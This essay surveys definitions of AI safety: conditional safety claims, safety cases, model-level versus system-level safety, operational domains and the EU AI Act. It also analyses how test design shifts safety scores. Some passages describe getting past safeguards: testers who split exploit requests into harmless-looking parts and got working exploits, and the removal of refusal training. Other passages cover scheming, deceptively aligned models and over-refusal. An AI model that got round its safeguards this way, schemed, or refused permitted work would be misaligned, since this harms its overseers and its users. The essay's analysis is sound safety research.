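# What it means for an AI system to be safe: conditional definitions and the estimation of risk per task

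## What a claim of safety has to specify

In the engineering sense, an artificial intelligence (AI) system is safe when the risk of harm from its use stays below a level that people are willing to accept. Aircraft designers and reactor operators have worked with this idea for decades. It is harder to apply to AI because the same chatbot can draft a wedding speech, advise a nurse on a dose and write code for a factory robot, and the risk is different each time. A claim that an AI system is safe therefore has to specify what the system does and for whom, who decides what counts as harm, how much harm is acceptable, and how long the assurance lasts.

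ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write technical standards, advises against using "safe" as a descriptive adjective because the public tends to take it as a promise of freedom from all risk. It recommends naming the objective instead, as in "protective helmet" rather than "safety helmet". A general-purpose AI system has no single objective to name, so anyone who calls it safe has to specify what they mean.

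### The basic terms

The same guide defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on how exposed people are to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and whether anyone can still avoid or limit the damage. Suppose a medical chatbot tends to confuse two drugs with similar names. The confusion is the hazard, a wrong answer to a nurse is the hazardous event, and the overdose is the harm. A pharmacist who reads the answer first could prevent the overdose. ISO/IEC defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level people accept in a given context, based on the current values of their society.

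A *model* is a trained network with fixed weights (the numbers it learned in training). It turns an input into a probability distribution over outputs, so it may give different answers to the same question. A *system* is the model together with its instructions, tools, permissions, safeguards and monitoring, as people use it. A *safeguard* is any measure that prevents or limits harm from the model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, or banning an abusive account. Researchers disagree about whether safety is a property of the model or the system; the claims below are about systems.

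A safety claim can rest on tests of an AI system's capability or of its propensity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally defines capability as what a system can do and propensity as what it tends to do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a stricter definition of capability from the philosophers Harding and Sharadin, under which a machine-learning system has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". A model that can work out a fatal dose of insulin but nearly always refuses to has the capability and a low propensity. If a model lacks the capability because it never learned any pharmacology, it may still give out fatal doses by mistake.

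A system may give few harmful answers because it is unable to produce them or because it tends to refuse. An unable system can start producing them once someone supplies the missing knowledge or a better tool, while a refusal fails when someone finds a wording that gets past it. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) criticises many existing propensity tests for failing to separate ability from tendency. When the test situations vary in difficulty, a single score combines what the system tends to do with what it can do, and the score changes with the mix of situations the testers chose.

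### The form of the claim

With these terms, a complete claim takes the following form:

> System S is safe for tasks D, in setting C, by judge and test method E, below threshold T, over period P.

D is the mix of queries or tasks that the system receives. C covers the users, their means of checking an output, and whatever else surrounds the system. E names the person, rule or model that decides whether an output is harmful, the harms on that judge's list, and the way testers collect the outputs. T is the limit of acceptable risk, and P is the span of time for which the claim holds. If R stands for the risk, the test supports the claim when

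$$R_E(S, D, C, P) < T$$

The subscript is there because different tests of the same system can yield different estimates. R has no value until everything inside the brackets is specified.

Other researchers have arrived at much the same form. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes "constrained claims", such as the claim that a system is safe for text-only inputs from internal sources when authorised employees use it. That wording specifies S, D and C but not the judge, the threshold or the period, so two honest assessors could still disagree. In a variant, the claim holds only while the system stays inside a validated operating envelope, and the system must halt, degrade or hand over to a human when it leaves.

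There is little disagreement that context matters to the safety of an AI system. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) says that participants in the US National Science Foundation workshop agreed that the same action can be a nuisance in one place and a catastrophe in another. Its example is a robot that spills water, which does less harm in a laboratory than in the home of someone who needs assistance. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, makes the stronger claim that nobody can assure the safety of an AI system without considering an intended use.

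*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives an example of how much the other terms can change when the setting changes. It adapts a Google DeepMind safety argument to RobotCorp, a robot maker where a coding agent built on the Gemini 2.5 model writes product code. The harms become physical and may occur years after the agent wrote the code. Ordinary bad code now matters, not just deliberate sabotage by the agent. The threshold for unacceptable harm drops from $1 billion to $10 million.

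### One assistant, seven verdicts

In this example, which uses invented figures, hospital nurses ask a medical AI assistant about adult doses of common drugs, and a ward pharmacist checks every answer before anyone acts on it. Two senior pharmacists review a large sample of the answers and find that 2 in 1,000 would injure a patient if followed. The ward pharmacist misses 5% of such errors, so 1 answer in 10,000 leads to a harmful dose. The hospital's limit is 2 in 10,000, for one year, so the assistant is safe under these conditions. Each row of the table after the first changes one condition and keeps the rest.

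| What changes | Harmful answers per 1,000 | Share the check misses | Harmful doses per 10,000 answers | Limit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 5% | 1 | 2 | Safe |
| S: the supplier removes the drug-handbook lookup | 10 | 5% | 5 | 2 | Not safe |
| D: the questions concern newborns | 8 | 5% | 4 | 2 | Not safe |
| C: patients use it at home, with no pharmacist | 2 | 100% | 20 | 2 | Not safe |
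| E: the judges also count missing warnings as harmful | 6 | 5% | 3 | 2 | Not safe |
| T: the hospital tightens its limit | 2 | 5% | 1 | 0.5 | Not safe |
| P: a second year, after dosing guidance has changed | 5 | 5% | 2.5 | 2 | Not safe |

The largest increase in harm comes from the change in setting. The assistant gives the same answers at home as on the ward, but twenty times as many of them cause harm because no one at home catches its errors, as someone did on the ward. A buyer who looked only at the supplier's figure of 2 in 1,000 would see no difference between the two deployments.

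The rows for E and T differ from the others because changing E or T changes only the verdict. If the reviewers adopt a stricter list or the hospital lowers its limit, the answers and doses stay the same, and no patient is better or worse off. A dispute about whether the assistant is safe may therefore be about facts, such as how often it gets newborn doses wrong, or about standards, such as whether a missing warning counts. More testing will settle only the disputes about facts.

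For simplicity, the calculation assumes that the rates are known, that every harmful dose is equally severe, and that the pharmacist's miss rate stays at 5%. The last assumption is doubtful, because a person who reads 998 correct answers out of 1,000 may well stop reading closely.

### Arguing the claim: safety cases

Someone still has to defend a claim of this form. High-risk industries usually do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given operating environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Car makers, hospitals and the owners of high-rise buildings have since adopted them, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety policies.

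The argument usually runs from the top down. Feakins and colleagues sketch one for an advanced general-purpose model, with the top-level goal that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact in a stated operational context. The developer has to specify the system, the impact and the context. The next level lists the hazardous events, which in their sketch are a model that only appears to share its developers' aims and a model that helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Each event needs controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, and each control needs evidence such as test results. Some risk always remains, and a named risk owner has to accept it or put more resources into reducing it.

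They complain that existing safety cases for advanced AI concentrate on the moment of release. A developer tests the finished model, finds nothing wrong and concludes that it is safe to deploy. Aerospace engineers instead argue that an aircraft is safe because of design decisions made throughout its development, and they treat test flights without a crash as only one part of the case. The criticism is fair as far as the published sketches go, but AI developers may be unable to provide the evidence it calls for. An engineer can explain why a wing holds, but for most behaviours of a large model nobody can yet identify the design decision that produced them, so developers have to rely more on tests of the finished product.

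### What writers on AI mean by "safe"

In the same tradition, *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2025) gives the definition closest to the claim above, "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". The word "use" makes safety depend on the task and the setting. An AI that steers a car can cause harm directly, while one that advises a doctor can cause it through the doctor, who is supposed to make the final decision, so an assessor has to know which kind of system they are assessing. Whether a risk is "unacceptable" depends on whom it has to be acceptable to and what else is taken into account. Habli regards both as social questions, which the people who bear the risk should help answer.

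Habli also denies that risk is an objective quantity to be calculated, since it depends on uncertainties that are hard to quantify, such as how people will use the tool. This limits the usefulness of the inequality given earlier, which records the choices someone has made but cannot ensure that the risk estimate is good. The difficulty is worst for general-purpose models, whose developers often deliberately avoid naming a purpose. Habli's definition seems to imply that a model with no stated use is neither safe nor unsafe, because nobody has yet made a claim about it that evidence could support or undermine.

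*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) instead defines safety as a property of the system: it avoids causing unintended harm despite uncertainty about inputs, goals, training data or deployment conditions. The system therefore has to withstand the conditions that Habli would write into the claim. This is a sensible aim for designers, but as a test it requires the system to be safe in every setting, and the hospital assistant fails because it is not safe outside the ward.

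The rival definition also excludes intentional harm, which it assigns to security. Habli similarly treats malicious harm as a security event. But ISO/IEC tell designers to allow for reasonably foreseeable misuse, and a patient could foreseeably ask the home version for a lethal dose. Under either label, the description of D should specify whether it includes such requests.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, ask a different question: what makes research AI safety research? Their answer, the Safety Conception, is that it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They defend it against two narrower views. The Catastrophic Conception limits the field to disasters from future systems, and the Engineering Conception limits it to the methods of safety engineering. Part of their argument is that the narrower views separate related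 problems. A boundary between "social" and "catastrophic" harm, for example, would divide hate speech from bomb-making instructions, even though language models produce both because of the text they learned from.

The other part is a practical argument that a research community should prevent more harm if it ranks projects purely by how much harm they would prevent than if it excludes some in advance. Harding and Kirk-Giannini respond to the worry that work on catastrophes would then lose out. They say it would lose only its automatic priority, and would come first whenever its merits put it first. That holds if people can judge the merits. Where estimates are very poor, as they are for unprecedented disasters, a fixed priority might do better than a ranking built on guesses, and the paper does little to rule this out. Its definition also doesn't tell anyone when a particular system is safe.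 The definition bears on that question through E, since it gives no reason to strike any kind of harm off the judge's list beforehand.

Fearnley and Habli (2025) argue in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that the list of harms covered by AI "safety" has grown. They borrow the idea of concept creep from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who described how words such as "bullying" and "trauma" came to cover new kinds of case and milder ones. Their baseline is safety science, which is concerned with harm to health, property and the environment. They argue that "safety" in AI has expanded from there to include systemic injustice and human extinction, as well as milder effects on mood and mental wellbeing.

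They take no position on whether this wider meaning of safety is progress. It has the benefit of forcing the author of a safety case to state which harms the case covers. But they also quote the philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained that a 2023 summit declaration had stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". Two assessors can agree on every fact about a companion chatbot and still reach opposite verdicts on its safety, because one counts only physical injury and severe trauma while the other also counts loneliness and dependence.

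### The objection that a useless system is safe

A developer can meet any of these definitions with a useless system. An assistant that answers every question with "ask your doctor" gives no harmful doses and stays below any threshold. Nate Soares, who works on the risks of advanced AI, made a similar point about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. *What does it mean for an AGI to be 'safe'?*, posted under his forum name, So8res (2022), objects that people hear "safety" and conclude that a harmless, useless AGI would count as success. Soares argued that systems that will not destroy the world already exist, and that the hard part is building one that is safe and can also do something that matters, which for him meant ending the period in which anyone could build an AGI that kills everybody.

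Soares himself calls an AGI safe if deploying it carries at most a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. The hospital in the example would not call that safe. Soares chose this threshold because he expected catastrophe by default, and because he thought that a team able to bring the risk from a *useful* AGI down to 50% could lower it much further without great difficulty. The threshold makes sense only if the task is also specified, since anyone can meet it with a system too weak to be useful.

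In a reply to So8res, David Johnston asked whose 50% it was, and whether two such AGIs, deployed in parallel universes with small random differences, would have only a 25% chance of both killing a billion people. The chance would be 25% if the two outcomes were independent. If the 50% instead expresses doubt about whether the training method works at all, the two AGIs succeed or fail together, and the chance that both kill a billion people is still 50%. Anyone who states a safety threshold as a probability has to specify which of these they mean.

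A commenter named aogara rejected the picture of one system and one decisive act, and described safety as an ongoing process with several layers, including monitoring. Rob Bensinger, who sided with Soares, accepted this description but doubted that it offered a real alternative, since somebody would still have to stop dangerous AGIs from spreading. ThomasW thought Soares was addressing the wrong misreading. He said that few researchers were concluding that they should build impotent systems, and that "produce good outcomes" was so vague that everyone would take it to mean what they were already doing. ThomasW's objection is about communication and doesn't refute Soares's logical point.

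Aleksi Maunu asked when pursuing safety would ever conflict with a good long-run future, and gave the example of permanent surveillance that stops advanced AI from being built. Linch added economic stagnation. Both avoid the listed harm by giving up what people wanted the technology for, as an assistant that always says "ask your doctor" does on a smaller scale.

Safety engineers have a partial answer, because for ISO/IEC the tolerable level of risk already depends on suitability for purpose and on what is achievable at reasonable cost. A product that does nothing is not suitable for its purpose. A more direct remedy is to include usefulness in D. The hospital can require the assistant to answer at least nine in ten of the nurses' dose questions, and apply its limit of 2 in 10,000 to those answers. An assistant that refuses every question then fails the first requirement, even if it meets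 the second.

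## Whether safety belongs to the model or to the system in use

A hospital that buys an AI medical assistant cares about the whole system, but much of the work on AI safety concerns the model alone. Companies have testers attack a model before release (red teaming), researchers train models to refuse harmful requests, and legislators look for an amount of training computation above which a model counts as dangerous. In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that all of this work assumes a model can be safe or unsafe on its own, and that this assumption is false with a few exceptions.

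### The facts a model cannot see

Their argument is mainly about misuse. Whether an output does harm depends on who asked for it and what that person does next. The model has access only to the text it receives, and a malicious user will leave out anything incriminating. When an honest and a malicious request have the same wording, the model has no basis for treating them differently, so it can refuse the malicious user only by also refusing the honest one.

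Suppose 1,000 people send a model the same request and 10 of them are malicious. A model that always answers helps 990 honest people and 10 malicious ones. If further training makes it refuse half the time, it helps about 495 honest people and 5 malicious ones. Malicious users still get 1% of the answers, and would at any refusal rate below 100%, because the refusals depend only on the text. Lowering that share requires information that isn't in the text.

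Phishing is Narayanan and Kapoor's clearest example. A phishing email may just remind someone of a deadline and ask them to open a link. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model never receives, so a model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails. They apply the same reasoning to biological weapons. Most of the questions a would-be bioterrorist asks are about synthetic biology in general, and a model that had to be certain of not helping would have to refuse all questions about bioengineering. Disinformation doesn't require false output, because a propagandist can have a truthful model summarise real news stories and then add the misleading context without the model.

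Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model can refuse to make them without information about the context. The same goes for reproducing copyrighted text from memory. Their list originally included sexual images of adults made without consent, until a reader pointed out that the model can't determine whether the person consented. Many developers make their models refuse all nudity anyway, and Narayanan and Kapoor think this is a reasonable tradeoff, whereas refusing all emails would not be. The correction weakens their general argument a little, because it shows that even when a model can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, refusing both may be acceptable if this blocks little that people need.

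They also think the argument is weaker for accidents and bias, and they accept that it makes sense to test models for wrong legal or medical advice. Even then, a test result can fail to hold in the setting where the model is used. An essay on AI as "normal technology" from the Knight First Amendment Institute describes a sepsis prediction tool from the company Epic that seemed accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which appears in old records but hasn't happened yet when a doctor needs the warning.

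Narayanan and Kapoor recommend putting most defences against misuse where attackers use the output. For example, an email scanner can check a link that the model never received when it wrote the message. A company that hosts a model can also review an account's whole history, which reveals more about intent than a single query. They want assessors to estimate marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond that of existing models and other tools. They argue that any model can be misused, so red teamers should give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do instead of testing whether misuse is possible. They want outside groups to lead this work, because a developer that discovers a dangerous use it cannot prevent would have to admit to releasing the model anyway.

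### What testers can settle at the model

Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures should be applied to the model and others to the system or the setting, and that choosing between them takes skill. This claim is about where to intervene, so it is compatible with most of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about whether anyone can judge a model safe without knowing its setting. Better training could reduce the medical assistant's dosing errors both on the ward and at home, but whether the remaining errors are tolerable would still depend on who checks the answers.

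Regulators test aircraft and medicines even though people can use both for bad ends, which seems to support the model-level view. But the tests are for ordinary and perhaps mildly careless use, so they already assume a setting.

A model comes closest to being safe in itself when it lacks a dangerous capability. If it can't write a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), it can't write one even for a criminal who hides their intentions. Testers can then claim, for a very wide range of settings, that the model adds no danger of this kind to any system that isn't already dangerous without it.

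*Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) calls for hard limits on what models can do, even when someone tries to get around them. Developers could impose these limits through training data, changes to the weights, or filters around the deployed system. The paper recommends combining all three because each fails in a different way when used alone. It also acknowledges that knowledge is dual-use. The same biology may underlie both a vaccine and a weapon, so removing it from the model harms honest users much as a refusal would.

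### When the weights are public

Open-weight models are a difficult case for both positions. Anyone can download such a model and run it on their own machine, without the developer's filters, monitoring or account bans. Refusal training comes with the weights, but users can often remove it by training the model further.

Developers who release open weights can't rely on safeguards around the model, because the user decides whether to keep them. When Narayanan and Kapoor say that safety belongs to the system, they mostly have other defences in mind, such as email scanners, which work as well against an open model as against a closed one. They infer that open and closed releases might not differ much in safety, though they grant that only closed models let the developer monitor queries. Cullen's position has the opposite difficulty. Measures at the model are the only ones a developer can be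 sure of shipping with the weights, but a determined user can undo refusal training, the most familiar of them.

The case for examining the model alone is strongest when the developer has least control over the setting. A developer that publishes weights can't choose C, the users and surroundings in the safety claim, and can't recall the copies. Before publishing, it has to ask what a capable and malicious user could do with the model alone, and how much that adds to what such a user can already do (the marginal risk). In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor reported that the marginal risk from open models was low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities but substantial for making intimate images without consent. The cybersecurity finding concerned models far weaker than those of 2026, so it offers little reassurance about a new release.

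### Claiming safety inside a declared domain

A standard way to limit a safety claim about a self-driving car is to declare its operational design domain, the conditions under which engineers designed it to work. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) quotes a definition that includes restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain road features. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund and Warg, 2025) uses the domain to specify the intended context that a safety claim covers. For example, a claim that a car is safe on a motorway in clear weather does not cover a city street in snow.

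In the general claim, the domain fixes D and C. It can also rule out actions the system is physically able to take. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper on agents built from language models, gives the example of a robot that could get through a crowded hospital corridor, although the hospital's rules forbid this at certain hours. The software the paper proposes would cut the robot's plan down to the permitted part.

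One argument is that a system with no declared domain counts as unsafe. An engineer rates a metal rod for a certain load, at certain temperatures, for a certain time, so a test can show whether the rod passes or fails. Nobody has written such a specification for a language model, so no test result counts as a failure, and a model that can't fail a safety test can't pass one either. On this view, a model is unsafe unless its developer states what it is safe for, verifies it against a relevant standard and tells people not to use it for anything else.

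The objection to this argument uses the same rod. If the rod meets the safety standard for a car part, the car would be just as safe had nobody ever written the standard, because the steel would be the same. Installing the rod without a standard would be foolish, since nobody would have good reason to think it would hold, but it could still be safe. A standard is also useful only if it is reasonable, and at some point people have to judge that without relying on another standard.

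The objection is correct about the rod. Once the rod's use is fixed, so is its risk, and the standard affects only what anyone is entitled to claim. A language model with no stated purpose, unlike the rod, has no fixed use, so it has no single risk. Habli's definition would make it neither safe nor unsafe, but a hospital should still decline to buy it.

A declared domain is of little use unless the developer also declares what the system is. *AI Safety* (2026) notes that an agent with its own tools and filters can become one component of a larger system that adds more monitoring, and an assessor may then have to judge the larger system. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) discusses a review of Google DeepMind's argument that its model was unable to scheme, that is, to pursue hidden aims against its developers. The outside reviewers didn't have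 a sufficient description of the deployed system, so they had to construct one themselves. They wanted to know where the system might hold knowledge about its own deployment, where its goals came from, and how human and technical controls affected its planning.

### Why general-purpose models are hard to bound

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) made an early proposal for defining operating domains for general-purpose models. The scheme has five categories: the application, the people involved, the route by which harm could arise, the protected characteristics of those affected, and the assets at stake. Assessors would assess the risk of each intended use separately. Khlaaf compares this with aviation, where authorities certify specific aircraft designs against specific requirements and have no procedure for approving vehicles in general.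 The scheme helps assessors look for hazards systematically, but it doesn't measure how likely each hazard is, which Khlaaf treats as an open problem.

More recent proposals are most convincing for agents with narrow jobs. *SecODD* (2026) defines a domain for agents that defend computer networks as a set of permitted combinations:

$$\text{domain} \subseteq \text{assets} \times \text{time windows} \times \text{data sensitivity} \times \text{responses}$$

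An agent might have permission to isolate a test machine during a maintenance window but only to raise an alert about a live customer database. A company that distinguished four kinds of asset, four time windows, three levels of sensitivity and seven responses would have 336 combinations to allow or forbid, few enough for people to review one by one. The domain can also change with circumstances. The agent may temporarily be allowed to isolate a live machine if there are strong signs of a ransomware attack and a recent check has found the system trustworthy.

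Nobody can list every situation in which a general chatbot will be used. Even for driving, according to *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, it is impossible to enumerate every situation, and tests should cover the essential ones. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes deriving the operating conditions from data, because experts find it hard to specify them for a complex system. That could help with an established use, but a new use has no operating data yet.

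Chatbots also have trouble detecting when they have left their domain, which is mostly not a problem for cars. A car has sensors that can detect heavy rain, so it can slow down or stop. The hospital assistant has no sensor that distinguishes a nurse from a patient who has borrowed the nurse's login. The text of a conversation may not contain the fact that puts it outside the domain, which is the problem Narayanan and Kapoor identified.

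Current models have trouble even with boundaries they could detect from the text. *OffTopicEval* (2025) tested whether language models set up for a specific purpose would accept and refuse the right queries. Every model was far from reliable, although extra instructions in the prompt substantially improved refusals. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) aims for a guarantee instead. It pairs a capable general model with a small model trained only on text from the domain, and uses the small model to restrict what the general one can output. This keeps the system on topic, but an on-topic answer can still cause harm, for example by recommending a fatal drug dose.

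*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron, and suggests simpler models for many safety-critical settings. Simpler models can perform worse, however. In the domain-certification experiments, a small model trained for the task was roughly 30% less accurate than the general model, though the task was artificial and used strings of characters. The paper's conclusion is also stronger than it needs to be. Its argument rules out a single safety claim covering every job a general-purpose model could do, but a hospital can still use such a model for one narrow job and claim safety for that job only.

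### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (2024) regulates both systems and models. For systems, it starts from the intended purpose, meaning the use, context and conditions that the provider describes in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A system intended for screening job applicants generally counts as high-risk, while one that uses the same model to draft wedding speeches does not. A company that redirects a general-purpose system to a high-risk use takes on a provider's duties.

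Providers of high-risk systems must assess the risks of both the intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. The medical assistant's supplier would still be responsible for home use, even if the manual said "for nurses only", if it had good reason to expect that patients would use the assistant too. D therefore includes more than the uses the provider wants, but not everything that anyone could conceivably try.

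The Act also imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models, whatever product the model ends up in. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have additional duties, including adversarial testing, and the law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Narayanan and Kapoor object to this way of regulating and described policymakers as having settled more or less arbitrarily on a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>. The amount of computation also doesn't indicate the setting in which people use a model. There is still a practical reason to regulate the model, because its developer is usually the only party that can test it thoroughly before release, and a flaw in the weights can affect every product built on them.

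### One model released as two systems

On 1 September 2026 the AI company Anthropic released one model under two names. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. Fable is available to the public, with extra safeguards against misuse in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos is for vetted people and organisations, with some of those safeguards relaxed. Anthropic had done the same in June with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

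Fable's cybersecurity safeguards work in two stages. A probe monitors the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, and flags conversations that seem related to cybersecurity. A separate classifier model then examines the flagged conversations, and both results determine whether a request is blocked. On most interfaces, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests. Fable is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled programs, because Anthropic considers searching compiled programs more typical of attackers.

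Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that Fable answers elementary and medical questions in biology but redirects requests about life-science research and development to other models. This is close to the blanket refusal of bioengineering that Narayanan and Kapoor thought a reliable safeguard would need. The restriction burdens users less because Anthropic offers a substitute model to the public and Mythos to vetted scientists.

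*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) sets out the reasoning behind such vetting. A filter that infers the context from the request is easy to fool with an invented story, whereas an institutional affiliation or an identity check is harder to fake. Vetting thus supplies some of the information that the text lacks. The safety claims for the two releases differ accordingly:

| Part of the claim | Fable 5.1 | Mythos 5.1 |
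|---|---|---|
| S: the system | Shared weights, plus safeguards that redirect risky requests in biology and cybersecurity | Shared weights, with some of those safeguards relaxed for the user's field |
| D: the tasks | General use, including finding flaws in source code but not writing exploits | Also professional life-science research and, under a planned extension, more cybersecurity work |
| C: the users | The public | Vetted people and organisations |
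| E: the main cybersecurity evidence | Attempts to get past the safeguards | Tests of the model's capability with safeguards off |
| What could defeat the claim | A way around the safeguards | A vetted user with bad intentions, or a stolen account |

In capability tests with safeguards off, the model wrote full working exploits in 245 of 250 attempts on known flaws in the Firefox browser, in a setup without the browser's usual sandbox. This figure applies to the tool that vetted defenders may get to use. It is a poor measure of what the public can do with Fable, because the safeguards triggered consistently on Anthropic's cybersecurity tests and left Fable performing almost exactly like Opus 4.8. The published score also counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that developers would prefer not to discover such abilities. They assumed that a developer could not prevent the misuse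 it discovered, but Anthropic could at least restrict access.

Attempts to defeat Fable's safeguards are more informative. Testers from Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to reproduce exploits for publicly documented flaws, but never got a complete one from Fable alone. In ten sessions, however, they split the task into requests that looked defensive or educational and left out the target and the overall aim. Four of these sessions ended in a working exploit after a weaker second model supplied the critical steps. As in the phishing problem, the separate requests looked harmless and did not reveal their purpose. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do as well unaided, which would make the marginal risk small, but it does not present this as a test result.

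Changing the instructions alone can also alter how the same weights behave. When Anthropic sent the model clearly harmful requests through its developer interface with no system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message), 94.67% of the responses were harmless. On its consumer site, with a system prompt, the figure was 99.53%, making harmful responses about eleven times rarer. Anthropic ran both tests without the production classifiers and used deliberately strict grading, so the comparison is more useful than either rate by itself.

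Anthropic judges that the model can't replace the rare experts a team would need to develop new kinds of chemical or biological weapons. If that is right, it applies to both releases, Fable and Mythos, because the model lacks the capability. Anthropic also treats the model as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known weapons. It relies on classifiers, access controls and other measures to keep the risk of catastrophe from such help "low, but still not negligible". That estimate wouldn't hold if someone stole the weights and ran them without the safeguards, so Anthropic's measures include protection against theft. It also tries to prevent distillation, in which outsiders use a model's outputs to train a copy of its abilities, because they could release the copy without safeguards.

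## How the user, the request and the judge change the verdict

Safety tests often reduce a model's behaviour to one number, such as the share of its answers that a judge marked harmful. That number depends on three parts of the general claim: which requests the testers sent (D), which users they had in mind (C), and what the judge counts as a failure (E). Two scores that differ in any of these aren't comparable.

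### Four kinds of request

In an openly harmful request, the user states the purpose. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) includes in its test set a request for help with poisoning a maths teacher. A model fails if its answer gives usable help. It can pass without refusing outright if it explains the danger and reveals nothing useful for the crime. An answer that begins with a refusal can still fail. When asked how to destroy the evidence of a murder, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, replied that it couldn't help and then gave cleaning tips for avoiding suspicion.

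A request is ambiguous in purpose when an honest and a malicious person could send the same words, as in Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing example. A nurse and a poisoner might both ask the hospital assistant how much insulin would kill an adult, and the assistant can fail by helping the poisoner or by refusing the nurse. Testers have to decide in advance how many needless refusals they will accept to prevent one harmful answer. They may also disagree about which requests are ambiguous. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had GPT-4o label prompts as innocuous, dual-use or harmful, then checked 100 of the prompts by hand and agreed with 78% of the labels.

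Some requests are sensitive but harmless, such as a question about where to find resources on self-harm, and a model fails on these when it refuses needlessly. The benchmark XSTest contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, along with 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used only the unsafe prompts, which suited their question, but a model that refused everything would have got a perfect score.

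Finally, answering a request can be harmless for most users and dangerous for a vulnerable one. Ordinary weight-loss advice, for example, may harm someone with an eating disorder. The model fails if it gives that person this advice, but it also fails if it refuses to discuss weight with anybody, because the advice is safe for most users.

In the following invented example, testers send two assistants 100 requests of each kind and count the failures.

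| Kind of request | What counts as a failure | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful | Usable help | 0 | 20 |
| Ambiguous in purpose | More help than the testers allow, or refusal of what they allow | 10 | 15 |
| Harmless but sensitive | Needless refusal | 30 | 0 |
| Harmless for most people | Advice that would injure the vulnerable user, or needless refusal | 10 | 15 |
| All 400 requests | | 50 | 50 |

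Both assistants succeed 87.5% of the time. A mostly turns away people with legitimate questions, while B helps with a fifth of the openly harmful plans. A test made up only of openly harmful requests would rate A as perfect, and one made up only of sensitive requests would rate B as perfect. (Rewording a request can change the result too, even if its purpose stays the same.)

Whether further training has made a model safer can depend on which requests are used to test it. After Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B further on school maths problems, it gave harmful answers much less often than the original model on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests. But it gave them more often than the original on another 500 requests, which the researchers had selected for being unambiguously harmful.

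### The same advice for different users

Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, measured how much a safety rating changes when the judge knows who asked. They used 2,700 Reddit posts to produce 48 questions about health and personal finance, none containing personal details. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice then wrote profiles of fictional clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. Each profile had 14 facts, such as age, income, debts, family situation and health, and the highly vulnerable clients had several problems at once. The researchers kept 72 profiles, three per vulnerability level for each of eight themes.

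GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions. Another model, OpenAI's o3, judged the answers by rating how likely the advice was to cause harm, how severe the harm would be, and how adequate the safeguards were. It combined these ratings by set rules into a score from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). For example, an answer with both likelihood and severity at 5 or above should score no more than 2. The judge scored the same answers without any information about the user and again with a user profile.

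| Topic and model | User unknown | Low vulnerability | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health, GPT-5 | 5.08 | 5.36 | 4.54 | 3.03 |
| Health, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.98 | 5.12 | 4.01 | 2.82 |
| Health, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.06 | 5.33 | 4.18 | 2.88 |
| Finance, GPT-5 | 5.04 | 5.76 | 4.90 | 3.22 |
| Finance, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.62 | 5.36 | 4.36 | 2.86 |
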